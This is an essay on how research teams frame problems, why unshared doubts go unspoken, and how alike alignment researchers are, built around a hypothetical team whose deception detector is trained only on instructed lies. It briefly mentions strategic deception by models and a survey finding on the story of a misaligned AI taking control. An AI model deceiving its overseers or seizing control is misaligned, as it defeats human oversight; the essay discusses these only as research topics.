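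Friction would not reliably alert the team that its members mean different things by "deception". The newcomer might assume that everyone uses the word in the investigator's sense, and never ask. Or the five might argue for weeks about which dataset to use without realising that they disagree because they define the word differently. A difference in how people understand the word makes it possible to notice that one meaning has replaced another, but somebody still has to trace the argument back to that difference.

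### How teams settle on a problem

Researchers have paid much less attention to how teams formulate problems than to how they solve them. Baer and colleagues cite a study by Lyles of 33 cases in large American companies, in which 75% of the problems that went through a problem-solving process had to be reformulated. Poor first attempts seem to be common, at least in business. But these companies learned they needed to try again, perhaps because sales kept falling, whereas the detector team has no such warning.

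Baer and colleagues also describe a tendency to propose solutions too early. Every solution implies a way of formulating the problem, so whoever proposes one first can narrow what the team considers. People may do this to save effort or to steer the team towards a problem that suits them. The detector team planned from the start to train a probe, which favoured a kind of deception that the team could produce and label.

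A team may also reshape a problem to suit its skills. In another of Ostrowski's illustrations, civil engineers learn that the women of a remote village walk many miles to fetch water, and decide that the village needs a well. But the women enjoy the walk, because they are not otherwise permitted to leave their homes, so even an excellent well could make their lives worse.

Ostrowski studied how this fitting happens among 28 researchers who were preparing to apply for a multi-million-dollar engineering grant. They split into four teams, and each team had an hour to formulate a problem for the proposal. Two teams began with the question "What do we do first?" and the other two with "Where do we end up?"

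The teams that began with the first step tended to discuss one topic at a time. Their members spoke for an average of 100 words per turn, compared with 52 in the other teams, and more of them stayed silent for at least half the meeting (54% compared with 27%). Only one of these two teams finished a problem statement. It covered six research areas, and the members had expertise in four of them. In the teams that began with the goal, members built on each other's ideas more quickly. These teams' statements covered four and five areas, and at least one member had expertise in each area.

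The teams that began with the goal thus had problems that better fit their skills. Ostrowski saw little evidence that these teams had lost sight of the original concern. The dissertation explains how Ostrowski coded the fit with members' expertise, but it describes no comparable measure of whether the problem was the right one. The organisers had asked only for an important societal problem that autonomous technologies could help solve, so many problems would have qualified. With only four teams, Ostrowski makes no claim about cause and effect.

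The workshop also gives a reason to doubt that mixed teams will always disagree in useful ways. The researchers specialised in subjects as different as data privacy, organisational theory and automated transport, yet a quick reading of the transcripts suggested little conflict in any team. Ostrowski thinks that giving each team a common set of questions may have led its members to see the problem more similarly. People from different fields can evidently agree on a problem within an hour, which helps them write a grant proposal but leaves little time to find out what the others mean.

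### What the detector team could compare

The detector team has no answer key, but it could check for a swap against its own proposal. Each member could rate pairs of concepts when the team finishes the proposal and again before it submits the paper. Suppose everyone's rating for "deception" and "the model's own goals" falls from 7 to 2. The members would agree perfectly both times, so measuring the similarity between members would not reveal the change, but comparing the earlier ratings with the later ones would. The team would need to take the concepts from the proposal, because the spreadsheet has a column for "deceptive" but none for goals. This use of the method is only a suggestion, and it would fail if the four were already thinking of instructed lies when they wrote the proposal.

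The team could also adapt the measure that Baer and colleagues propose by listing everything that might explain the 96%. The probe might be responding to an intention to mislead, the falsehood of the answer, or the instruction in the prompt. The team can then design tests to rule out the second and third explanations.

But Baer and colleagues assume that a team's members collectively know enough to cover the problem. If all four researchers can think only of an intention to mislead, their list will have only that item, however carefully they run the meeting. If one of them thinks of the instruction, that person still has to mention it.

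## What happens to one member's doubt, and does open dissent help?

Suppose the newest member of the detector team has noticed that every lie in the data follows an instruction, and nobody else has. The team can discover the problem swap only if the member mentions this in a meeting and the others take it seriously. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how often this happens, mostly with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can find the best answer only by combining facts that different members hold.

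*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three jurors who all know the same two incriminating facts about a suspect. Each also knows one exonerating fact that the other two don't. Each juror therefore leans towards a guilty verdict, but between them they have three reasons to acquit and only two to convict. Assuming the facts are equally strong, the jurors will convict if they vote straight away but should acquit if they first share everything they know.

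### The student president experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. Some groups received complete descriptions. In the others, each student's sheet listed all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Together, the four sheets contained the complete descriptions, and the experimenters had warned the students that their sheets might differ.

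With complete descriptions, 83% of the groups chose A, but only 18% did when the information was divided. Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions and may have strengthened them. Where the sheets favoured B, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards.

Across the whole experiment, 52 of 56 groups chose a candidate who had at least as much support as any other when the discussion began. Seven groups chose A even though the information was divided among their members, and each had at least two members who favoured A from the start.

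### Why a fact known to one person is easy to lose

Stasser and Titus explained their result as a matter of sampling, which Cruz (1994) expresses as a formula in *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions*. Suppose each of n members mentions any fact they know with probability p, whatever the others do. A fact they all know comes up unless every member fails to mention it, so its chance of coming up is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, compared with p for a fact that only one member knows.

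With four members and p = 0.3, a fact that everyone knows comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, compared with 0.30 for a fact that only one person knows. In the detector team, everyone might know the 96% success rate, while only the newest member has noticed the instructions. If two members had noticed the instructions, the chance of someone mentioning them would rise to 0.51. Adding four people to the original four who know the success rate but haven't noticed the instructions would leave that chance at 0.30, while the chance of someone mentioning the success rate would rise to 0.94.

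The same arithmetic shows how the jurors could go wrong. With p = 0.3, each incriminating fact comes up with probability 0.66 and each exonerating one with probability 0.30. On average, the jurors would hear 1.3 incriminating facts and 0.9 exonerating ones, even though together they know more exonerating facts.

Getting everyone to speak more would most help doubts that only one member holds. If p, the chance that a member mentions a fact they know, doubled to 0.6 in a team of four, the chance that a fact known to all four comes up would rise from 0.76 to 0.97. For a fact known to only one member, it would rise from 0.30 to 0.60. But p is probably lower for doubts than for good news, because people tend to mention facts that support what they already favour.

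The formula is a simplification. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) recorded discussions in groups of three for *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Members mentioned 55% of the facts that only one of them knew and 79% of those that all three knew. With p at 0.55 for every fact, the formula predicts 91% for the shared ones. One possible reason for the difference is that p varies between facts, with some so dull that all three members leave them out.

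Cruz also describes an experiment by Boster and colleagues that the model doesn't explain well. The experimenters made the task more attractive to some groups, and 60% of the groups that started with a misleading preference then reached the right decision. Yet these groups were no more likely than others to bring up facts that went against their preference. They may have repeated such facts more often or given them more weight, so a group's decision may also depend on how it treats a doubt after someone mentions it.

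### How large the bias is

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.50 for sharing facts that only one member had, and 0.32 for how openly a team talked in general. General openness correlated more strongly with cohesion than sharing those facts did (0.31 against 0.11). A team can evidently talk a lot and feel close without hearing what only one member knows.

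Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also measured the bias towards shared facts, on a scale where zero means equal discussion of shared and unshared facts. The bias was 0.69 overall, 0.62 for tasks with a provable answer and 0.86 for matters of judgement, although the 0.86 comes from only four studies. Teams shared more information when their members were similar and when more of them could have found the answer alone, so they shared less when they had most to gain from it.

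Another meta-analysis, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), is described in *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023). It found that groups mentioned shared facts more than unshared ones by two standard deviations, a very large difference. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to make the correct decision than groups in which everyone had all of it. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that the meta-analysis covered 65 studies and that larger groups had longer discussions but spent a greater proportion of them on shared facts.

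A 2010 analysis of 45 results from 20 publications also found that groups favoured shared facts, but by less than the researchers had expected. The bias was weaker when groups chose between only a few options and talked for less than half an hour. Both conditions are common in laboratory experiments but rare in research teams, which may discuss many possible next steps for months. It is unclear whether the bias keeps growing over that time. *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) describes work by Larson and colleagues in which more unshared facts came up later in a discussion, as members ran out of shared ones, but groups often lose interest in new facts once they agree.

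Simple remedies for this bias have mostly failed. Greitemeyer and colleagues list several: telling members to collect all the facts before stating a preference, having them discuss by computer, holding them accountable for the decision, and warning them that they had different information. Telling members where to look for the facts they were missing did help, but in a real team hardly anyone knows beforehand where those facts are.

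### When the facts come out and nothing changes

Groups might favour shared facts partly because members can check them. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid students a dollar for each good rating of the candidate their group chose and subtracted fifty cents for each bad one. In one version, they cut the number of ratings so that groups should have found the best candidate about 75% of the time, given how much an average student remembered, but only 35% of groups did.

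Lightle and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to memory errors. When a student misremembered a shared rating, someone else usually corrected it, but nobody could correct a rating that only one student had seen. On this account, groups have good reason to spend time on shared facts, because they are clearing up contradictions. In an earlier version of the experiment, groups that took their information sheets into the meeting nearly always found the best candidate.

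The detector team's newest member could avoid this problem by opening the spreadsheet and showing the others the instructions. But people can see all the facts and still reach the wrong answer. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave participants misleading partial information about job candidates, then had them read a transcript of a discussion in which every fact came out. Most of them still didn't identify the best candidate, because they thought more highly of the facts that supported their first choice.

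In the transcript, the imaginary group members confirmed the shared facts, which could have made those facts more convincing. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, therefore ran one experiment in which nobody confirmed the facts behind a participant's first choice, and another in which the facts were not presented as a conversation. Participants still tended to keep their first choice. The researchers estimate that almost half of all groups would fail a hidden profile even if members exchanged every fact and coordinated perfectly. They think this can happen without dishonesty, because people may examine a fact more carefully when it contradicts what they believe, and so find more wrong with it.

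The success of the groups that kept their sheets need not contradict this, because their payment formula made a bad rating cost fifty cents whatever anybody thought of it. Faulmüller's participants were choosing a professor and had to decide for themselves how much it mattered that a candidate allowed no interruptions during lectures. The detector team's position is closer to theirs. All four members could accept that every lie in the data follows an instruction and still think it deserves only a sentence under limitations.

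Stasser and Stewart found that people's beliefs about the task also make a difference. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students read a murder mystery, with the critical clues divided among each group's members. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to determine who was guilty, and 67% of them identified the culprit. Others believed the evidence was insufficient and that they would have to make a judgement, and only 35% of these identified the culprit. The groups that thought they could solve the case focused more on the critical clues.

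Nobody can currently prove whether instructed lies are a good proxy for strategic deception, so the detector team may treat the question as a matter of opinion. The newest member might do better to ask a smaller question with a definite answer, which is harder to treat that way. For example, they could ask how many of the lies in the data have no instruction before them, and the answer would be none.

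### Disagreement among people who are all wrong

In the hidden profiles described so far, most members started with the wrong answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked whether it helps if members start with different wrong answers. They had 135 groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student's sheet listed three good points and three bad ones for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others. The researchers first asked the students which candidate they preferred, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

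| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members had complete information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups unsurprisingly do better when one member already has the right answer. They also did better when members merely disagreed, 26% against 7%, although this difference was barely statistically significant.

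The recordings suggest that disagreement helped by prompting more discussion. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Even when no member wanted C, disagreement led groups to talk more about it, and this statistically accounted for their better results. Four of the groups that agreed never mentioned a fact about C. One exchanged no facts at all because its members ended the discussion once they learned they had the same preference.

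Having one member disagree with the other two helped groups about as much as having all three disagree (20 of 46 groups succeeded, compared with 18 of 42).

However, about three-quarters of the groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong still failed. The researchers also couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random, because they had to match them by preference. Stasser and Titus had earlier tried to split some groups between B and C and found no benefit. Of those groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups they had steered towards B, and the difference was not significant. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues say this attempt to create disagreement didn't work very well because it relied on the information sheets alone.

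### Can someone play the part of a dissenter?

Dissent here means a member's sincere disagreement with the group's view. A team with no dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan, but experiments suggest that this is less effective than sincere dissent.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment comparing sincere dissent with devil's advocacy. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two others agreed with them on a low amount. In some versions, they also saw arguments for a high amount, presented either as another person's true opinion or as devil's advocacy requested by the experimenter. A program supplied the same arguments in both cases, so only the dissenter's apparent sincerity differed. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

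*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate in this earlier experiment mainly led people to think of further support for their original view. The paper's own experiment measured how many solutions people came up with and how good they were. Sincere dissent produced better results than a devil's advocate, whether participants knew that the advocate really held the assigned view, knew that the advocate held the opposite view, or knew neither. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggested that one reason is that it is impossible to have a real argument with somebody who is pretending. But these experiments measured what individuals thought of after meeting an opposing view, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured what groups decided.

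Assigned disagreement can still be useful. Greitemeyer and colleagues note that many studies have found that it improves group decisions, but that members in those studies all had the same information. They tested it on hidden profiles by having members of three-person groups take turns arguing for each option. These groups mentioned more shared and unshared facts than groups with a free discussion. With practice, they brought up more unshared facts, but their decisions did not improve significantly.

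*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal friction, which could make it harder to carry out their decisions. The benefit might also be smaller when the right answer is better hidden.

If the detector team appointed one of its four members to attack its result, that person could raise only objections they thought of. Someone who shared the team's framing would probably ask whether test questions had leaked into the training data, and stop after hearing that they hadn't. A colleague who sincerely believed that instructed lies are not deception would be more likely to raise that objection again after the others had answered it.

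### Dissent and conflict in working teams

Dissent might have different effects in teams that work together for months. De Dreu and West (2001), in *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation*, surveyed working teams and found that those with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only if members participated heavily in decisions. This seems plausible, since an objection is unlikely to change a plan if the objector has no say in it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that De Dreu and West relied on people's recollections of dissent. Members of a successful team may remember more open debate than there was because they assume that debate leads to success.

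Disagreement also has drawbacks. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) combined the results of earlier studies. As expected, teams with more personal conflict performed worse and had less satisfied members, but so did teams with more disagreement about the work itself, a kind of conflict many textbooks had described as beneficial.

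De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) covered 116 studies in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* and reached a milder conclusion. Personal conflict was still associated with worse results, but they found no strong negative relationship between performance and disagreement about the work. The relationship was more favourable when these disagreements were less closely tied to personal conflict, and when researchers measured performance by decision quality or financial results.

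Most of this evidence is correlational, and teams that are doing badly probably argue more. Still, it fits reasonably well with the laboratory results, in which dissent improved decisions but made discussions longer and sometimes damaged goodwill. The detector team would face these drawbacks even when the dissenter was wrong. A team trying to finish a paper by a deadline may well notice the extra meetings more than the mistakes it avoids.

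### Disagreeing about which problem it is

The dissenters in the hidden profile experiments disagreed about the answer to a question that someone else had written. The experimenters gave the students choosing a pilot a list of four candidates and told them that they held different facts and that their task was to find the one candidate who was clearly the best. The four researchers on the detector team have no such list, and nobody has told them that there is a better way to state their problem or that one of them may know something the others need to find it.

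Disagreement about A and B led the students to talk about C, who was on their list and whom they had all read about. Suppose instead that two members of the detector team argue about which of the model's layers the probe should read. They will talk for longer and bring up more facts about layers. They may eventually get to the labels, and a long meeting gives the newest member more chances to mention the instructions. But if nobody has noticed the instructions, n in the sampling formula is 0, and the chance that someone mentions them is 1 − (1 − p)⁰ = 0. The discussion could still lead someone to notice them.

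Nemeth said in the interview with Behavioral Scientist that a person who challenges a majority frees others to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong, so an argument about layers might make someone look again at the labels. The experiments don't show whether it would, because the researchers measured people's thoughts, solutions and choices within a given task, not whether anyone questioned the task. Kennedy's advisers in the missile crisis are a discouraging example, because they debated military options carefully without reopening the question of whether they needed a military option.

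A dissenter who questions how the group has framed the problem may also have more trouble being understood. A student who prefers candidate B is clearly answering the group's question, but a researcher who says the data contain no real deception may seem to be proposing a different paper. The others can then agree that the different paper would be interesting and continue with their own.

The experiments are therefore most informative about a team in which one member has already noticed the swap, and much less so about a team in which nobody has. In the first case, they suggest that the member may never mention it, that the others may undervalue the observation if it does come up, and that a sincere dissenter makes the team more likely to recognize the swap.

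### What speaking up costs in alignment work

Someone who dissents in a laboratory experiment risks half an hour of awkwardness with strangers. But a researcher who tells colleagues that their paper addresses the wrong question may later need them as co-authors or referees. In a small field, those colleagues may also review the researcher's grant applications or decide whom to hire.

Only the person who speaks up risks losing goodwill, while the whole team shares the benefit. To use invented numbers, suppose the newest member sees only a 10% chance that the worry about instructions is right and that nobody has already dealt with it. If both are true, catching the swap now would be worth 20 to each of the four team members. Raising the worry would lose the newest member 3 in goodwill. That is more than the 0.1 × 20 = 2 the member can expect to gain, so the member says nothing, although the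 team as a whole could expect to gain 8. The 10% estimate may itself be too low if it is based on the others' silence, since they could be keeping quiet for the same reason.

Nobody seems to have measured how much people in alignment research suffer for dissenting, although the AI researcher Richard Ngo has claimed that people in the field were afraid to criticise the powerful. The harm can be difficult to judge from outside. In a hypothetical case, a company dismisses a researcher who has criticised one of its safety papers. The company says the researcher shared confidential data, but the researcher says the criticism was the real reason.

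These statements alone would not be enough to settle which account is right, and both could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern, and an employer can enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose concerns are unwelcome.

Even if the researcher were entirely right, one case would be weak evidence of what usually happens to dissenters. Outsiders would probably hear of it only because somebody had lost a job. Researchers who object to a colleague's framing and keep their jobs do not make the news, whether or not they change the colleague's mind. To estimate how much dissent usually harms researchers, someone would have to follow many who disagreed with their teams, including those to whom nothing happened.

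A dismissal like this could still affect whether others speak up, because people decide based on the consequences they expect. Those who believe the dismissed researcher may expect worse consequences for any disagreement about safety. Those who believe the company may feel free to disagree with colleagues but become more careful about discussing unpublished work with outsiders. That caution could also matter when everyone on a team shares a framing, because an outsider might be the first to notice that the data do not match the question, but would probably need to see the data.

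## How alike are alignment researchers, and how did they come to be so?

An outsider can help the detector team only if its four members know someone who frames the problem differently. Whether they do depends on whom alignment researchers learn from, work with and hire. There is a fair amount of evidence that these are mostly people like themselves, but much less on whether they also frame their problems the same way.

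### How a team becomes like-minded

Intellectual homophily is part of a wider pattern in which people also associate with others of similar age, background or occupation. *Birds of a Feather*, a 2001 review of research on social networks by McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, describes homophily in marriage, friendship, work and many other ties. Some of it comes from choice, since people often prefer others like themselves. But people also mostly meet others like themselves, through studying the same subjects and working in the same places, so even someone without that preference tends to end up with similar friends. People who spend time together may also grow more alike.

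Suppose the founder of the detector team counts instructed lies as deception and recruits three colleagues. With invented numbers, the team could come to agree in any of these ways:

- In the field as a whole, 80% of researchers share the founder's view. If the founder recruits at random, the chance that all three recruits share it is 0.8³, or 51%.
- Only half the field shares the view, so random recruitment would give 0.5³, or about 13%. But the founder prefers like-minded colleagues, which raises each recruit's chance of agreeing to 80% and the chance for all three to 51%.
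- Half the field shares the view and the founder recruits at random, but 60% of the recruits who disagree come round within a year. Each then ends up agreeing with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which again gives 51%.

The four members of a team may agree because the whole field agrees, because the founder chose like-minded people, or because the team won newcomers over. The finished team would look the same in each case, and a map of who works with whom at one moment couldn't distinguish them either. An investigator would have to know what the members believed before they met and whom else the founder could have hired. Each case needs a different remedy. If the whole field agrees, the founder has to look outside it. A founder who prefers like-minded people needs another way of choosing members. A team that wins newcomers over could ask for their views in their first week and write them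 down.

### What co-authorship shows

The largest study of collaboration in this area examines the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers mostly study whether AI systems behave as intended and whether advanced ones could cause a catastrophe, while ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as bias. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged to be about one of the two subjects. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

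Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed. They also scored each author based on all of that author's papers, then mapped the links between the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection.

They report that 83.1% of co-author links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. The share was 73.5% among links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% among links involving an ethics researcher. The overall share can be higher than both because a link between the groups counts once in the total but lowers each group's share separately. For every 100 links between the groups, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which gives 277 out of 377 for safety, 214 out of 314 for ethics, and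 491 out of 591 overall.

It is less clear how the calculation treated the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But by their definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper would have to match only safety keywords and only ethics keywords. If the calculation had left out the mixed authors, every link would have been within one side, and the figure would have been 100%. The calculation must therefore have placed at least some mixed authors on one side, which makes the two camps look more separate than they are. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how in the paper, but they have since released their code and data, so somebody could check.

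Even if people chose co-authors without regard to subject, many links would join authors on the same side. Judging by the three percentages, safety authors hold about 55% of all link ends, so joining ends at random would put just over half the links within a side. Roytburg and Miller made a similar comparison by shuffling the labels among the authors, and found that the real figure was much too high to be chance.

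But shuffling is too easy a test, because co-authors share the keywords of the paper they wrote together, which makes their labels more likely to match. In a simple model, each author writes two papers, each with a different partner, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Another toss decides the label of anyone with one paper of each kind. Two people who wrote a safety paper together then each have a three-quarters chance of the label "safety", so their labels match with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%, even though nobody prefers co-authors from their own field. The real figure of 83.1% is still well above 63%, so some separation probably exists, but less than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

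The abstract also states that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the underlying results concern authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, they still lay on 86.4%. These few authors therefore connect researchers across the whole network, and they link safety with ethics about as much as they link everyone else.

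Safety researchers do seem to be closely connected with each other. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was thus slightly easier to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two fields are equally closed.

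### Differences within safety

A divide between safety and ethics is weak evidence of how people inside safety frame their problems. Suppose a researcher who counts instructed lies as deception writes a paper with one who does not. Both would be labelled "safety", so their collaboration would count as evidence of insularity, even though it brings together the two views that the detector team needs.

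The labels are also a poor guide to the small community around such a team. The safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "explainability", terms that many machine-learning researchers use without ever having thought of themselves as working on alignment. Roytburg and Miller excluded work available only as a preprint or blog post, the form in which much alignment research first appears.

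What counts as AI safety depends on how people frame it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining the field as all projects that aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about it. That definition would include most research on bias.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely write together, but they share some concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and safety papers with risks from future capabilities, but both covered problems with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

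Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers for *Studying People to Study AI*, finding most of them through a conference meant to bring the two fields together. The 32 who did mainly technical work collaborated across disciplines less often than the social scientists and governance researchers did. People who attend such a conference are probably more open to other fields than most researchers, so the survey may overstate how often technical researchers collaborate outside their own field.

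In a follow-up interview, one of the technical researchers said that the hard part was defining a bad output, and that "my work was assuming you have this defined". The detector team makes the same assumption about its column headed "deceptive". A social scientist on the project might have spent the first month on the definition, though the survey doesn't show that this would have improved the result.

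Technical alignment research also has distinct subcultures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot for a planned study of at least 30 alignment papers. In the pilot, worst-case testing was common practice in only a few subfields. It was absent from the papers on training models on human feedback and from those on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers from different subfields may therefore ask different questions about the same detector, and the four may sometimes find such questions without leaving alignment research.

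### How a framing spreads

Alignment research is still small enough for a few people and programmes to reach most of it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. They worked at some 70 organisations, more than half of which had five or fewer full-time equivalents. The numbers come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and guesswork. Readers said the counts for large companies looked low, and one estimated from earlier revisions that the true total could be 50% to 100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200 people.

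When a field doubles in three years, many of its members have only just learned how to state its problems. Many learn this in the same places, such as MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about the field's separation from academia, reports that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. Such strict selection gives the mentors a lot of influence over who enters the field, and it gives applicants a strong reason to learn how the mentors think.

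Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, studied how people concerned with AI safety came to form an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career with the community's advice, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading papers that other members have posted.

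Each of these can pass on a framing along with useful knowledge. Whoever writes a prize question decides what counts as an answer, and a forecaster has to define the event being predicted. Reading groups can pass on conclusions without the reasons for them. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post, warns that people may skim the texts, or notice they are confused, and still leave believing the conclusions. A student might learn this way that deception detectors are promising without asking what the training examples contain.

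Career advice also affects who joins the field. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field's academic origins have led it to admire original research more than building organisations, and that advisers such as the career charity 80,000 Hours mostly feature researchers. Its argument is about jobs rather than framings, but if the same few profiles keep appearing, people who see themselves in them are the most likely to apply.

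Supervisors can pass on a framing too. One student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser wanted only better benchmark scores, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" what they considered important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. The student still saw the problem differently, but readers of the thesis might not realize this.

Much of the field's money comes from a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The same circle of donors pays for much of the field's training, including MATS. Researchers who depend on one funder may describe their projects in the funder's terms,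 which could spread a shared framing. The concentration of money doesn't show that this has happened, because a large funder could also deliberately pay for rival approaches.

Personal ties overlap with professional ones. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff often work in the same buildings and are friends, housemates or partners. Criticizing a paper can therefore strain a friendship. But people may also raise doubts over dinner that they would not write in a review.

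The best evidence that such influence changes what people work on is commentary on the rapid growth of mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and traced it to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and associated grantmakers. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models in academia, pointed to students who needed advisers, funders who needed people to fund, and free pizza. These are the opinions of people with a stake in the matter, and the field may also have grown because it produced interesting results.

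### What alignment researchers believe

Surveys give more direct evidence of what researchers think than co-authorship or funding does. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Men outnumbered women almost nine to one, most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been involved in the field for less than two years. Roughly 55% called themselves politically progressive, and four people called themselves conservative.

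AE Studio recruited nearly all the alignment researchers in its survey by posting on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Researchers who avoid those forums are therefore largely missing, and the sample is probably more uniform than the field. Researchers of similar age or the same sex also don't necessarily frame alignment the same way. The survey found that scores for personality and moral values predicted people's positions on alignment questions better than chance. The women, who can't have numbered many more than a dozen, were somewhat more likely to want other disciplines involved and less likely to see alignment mainly as a matter of control. The kind of person who joins may therefore affect what the field believes, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

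The respondents were most enthusiastic about testing models for dangerous abilities and about interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. In general, they thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment and did not cover the plausible approaches well. More than 55% wanted the field to draw on more disciplines. In written answers, some described a small, insular community that followed a few leading thinkers and had no good way to correct itself. AE Studio itself pursues neglected approaches and says that this shaped its interest in the results. It used a language model to summarise the written answers.

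AE Studio also asked respondents to predict their colleagues' answers. They accurately predicted how promising their colleagues would find different research directions, but did badly on other questions. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, yet they predicted that most of their colleagues would. They also predicted that others would see AI capabilities and alignment work as incompatible, though most did not see them that way.

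Robert Baron's suggestion that members of ordinary groups misjudge how much they agree therefore has some support in this field. The newest member of the detector team could be wrong to assume that everybody else accepts the labels. But AE Studio asked about broad questions that people argue over in public, and nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers what they think their colleagues mean by "deception".

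Long conversations bring out more disagreement than a questionnaire. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, who were more divided than an outsider might infer. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI system takes control of the world, while two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four did not. The interviewer looked for people with diverse opinions, which would exaggerate the division. However, the interviewer could not recruit anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, and that absence would hide some of the disagreement.

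When the interviewer asked about the field's mistakes, common answers included too much insularity, too little independent thought, and too much reliance on theoretical argument. The last complaint is part of an old dispute. MIRI and those close to it worked for years on mathematical theories of how an ideal agent should reason, and many researchers who experiment on real models doubt that such work will help. Several interviewees criticised MIRI.

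Experts also differ over research priorities in AI reliability and security. In *Expert Survey* (2025), they disagreed more about how to put safety mechanisms into practice than about how to evaluate risks. They also disagreed about some theoretical work, especially whether anyone could make progress on it.

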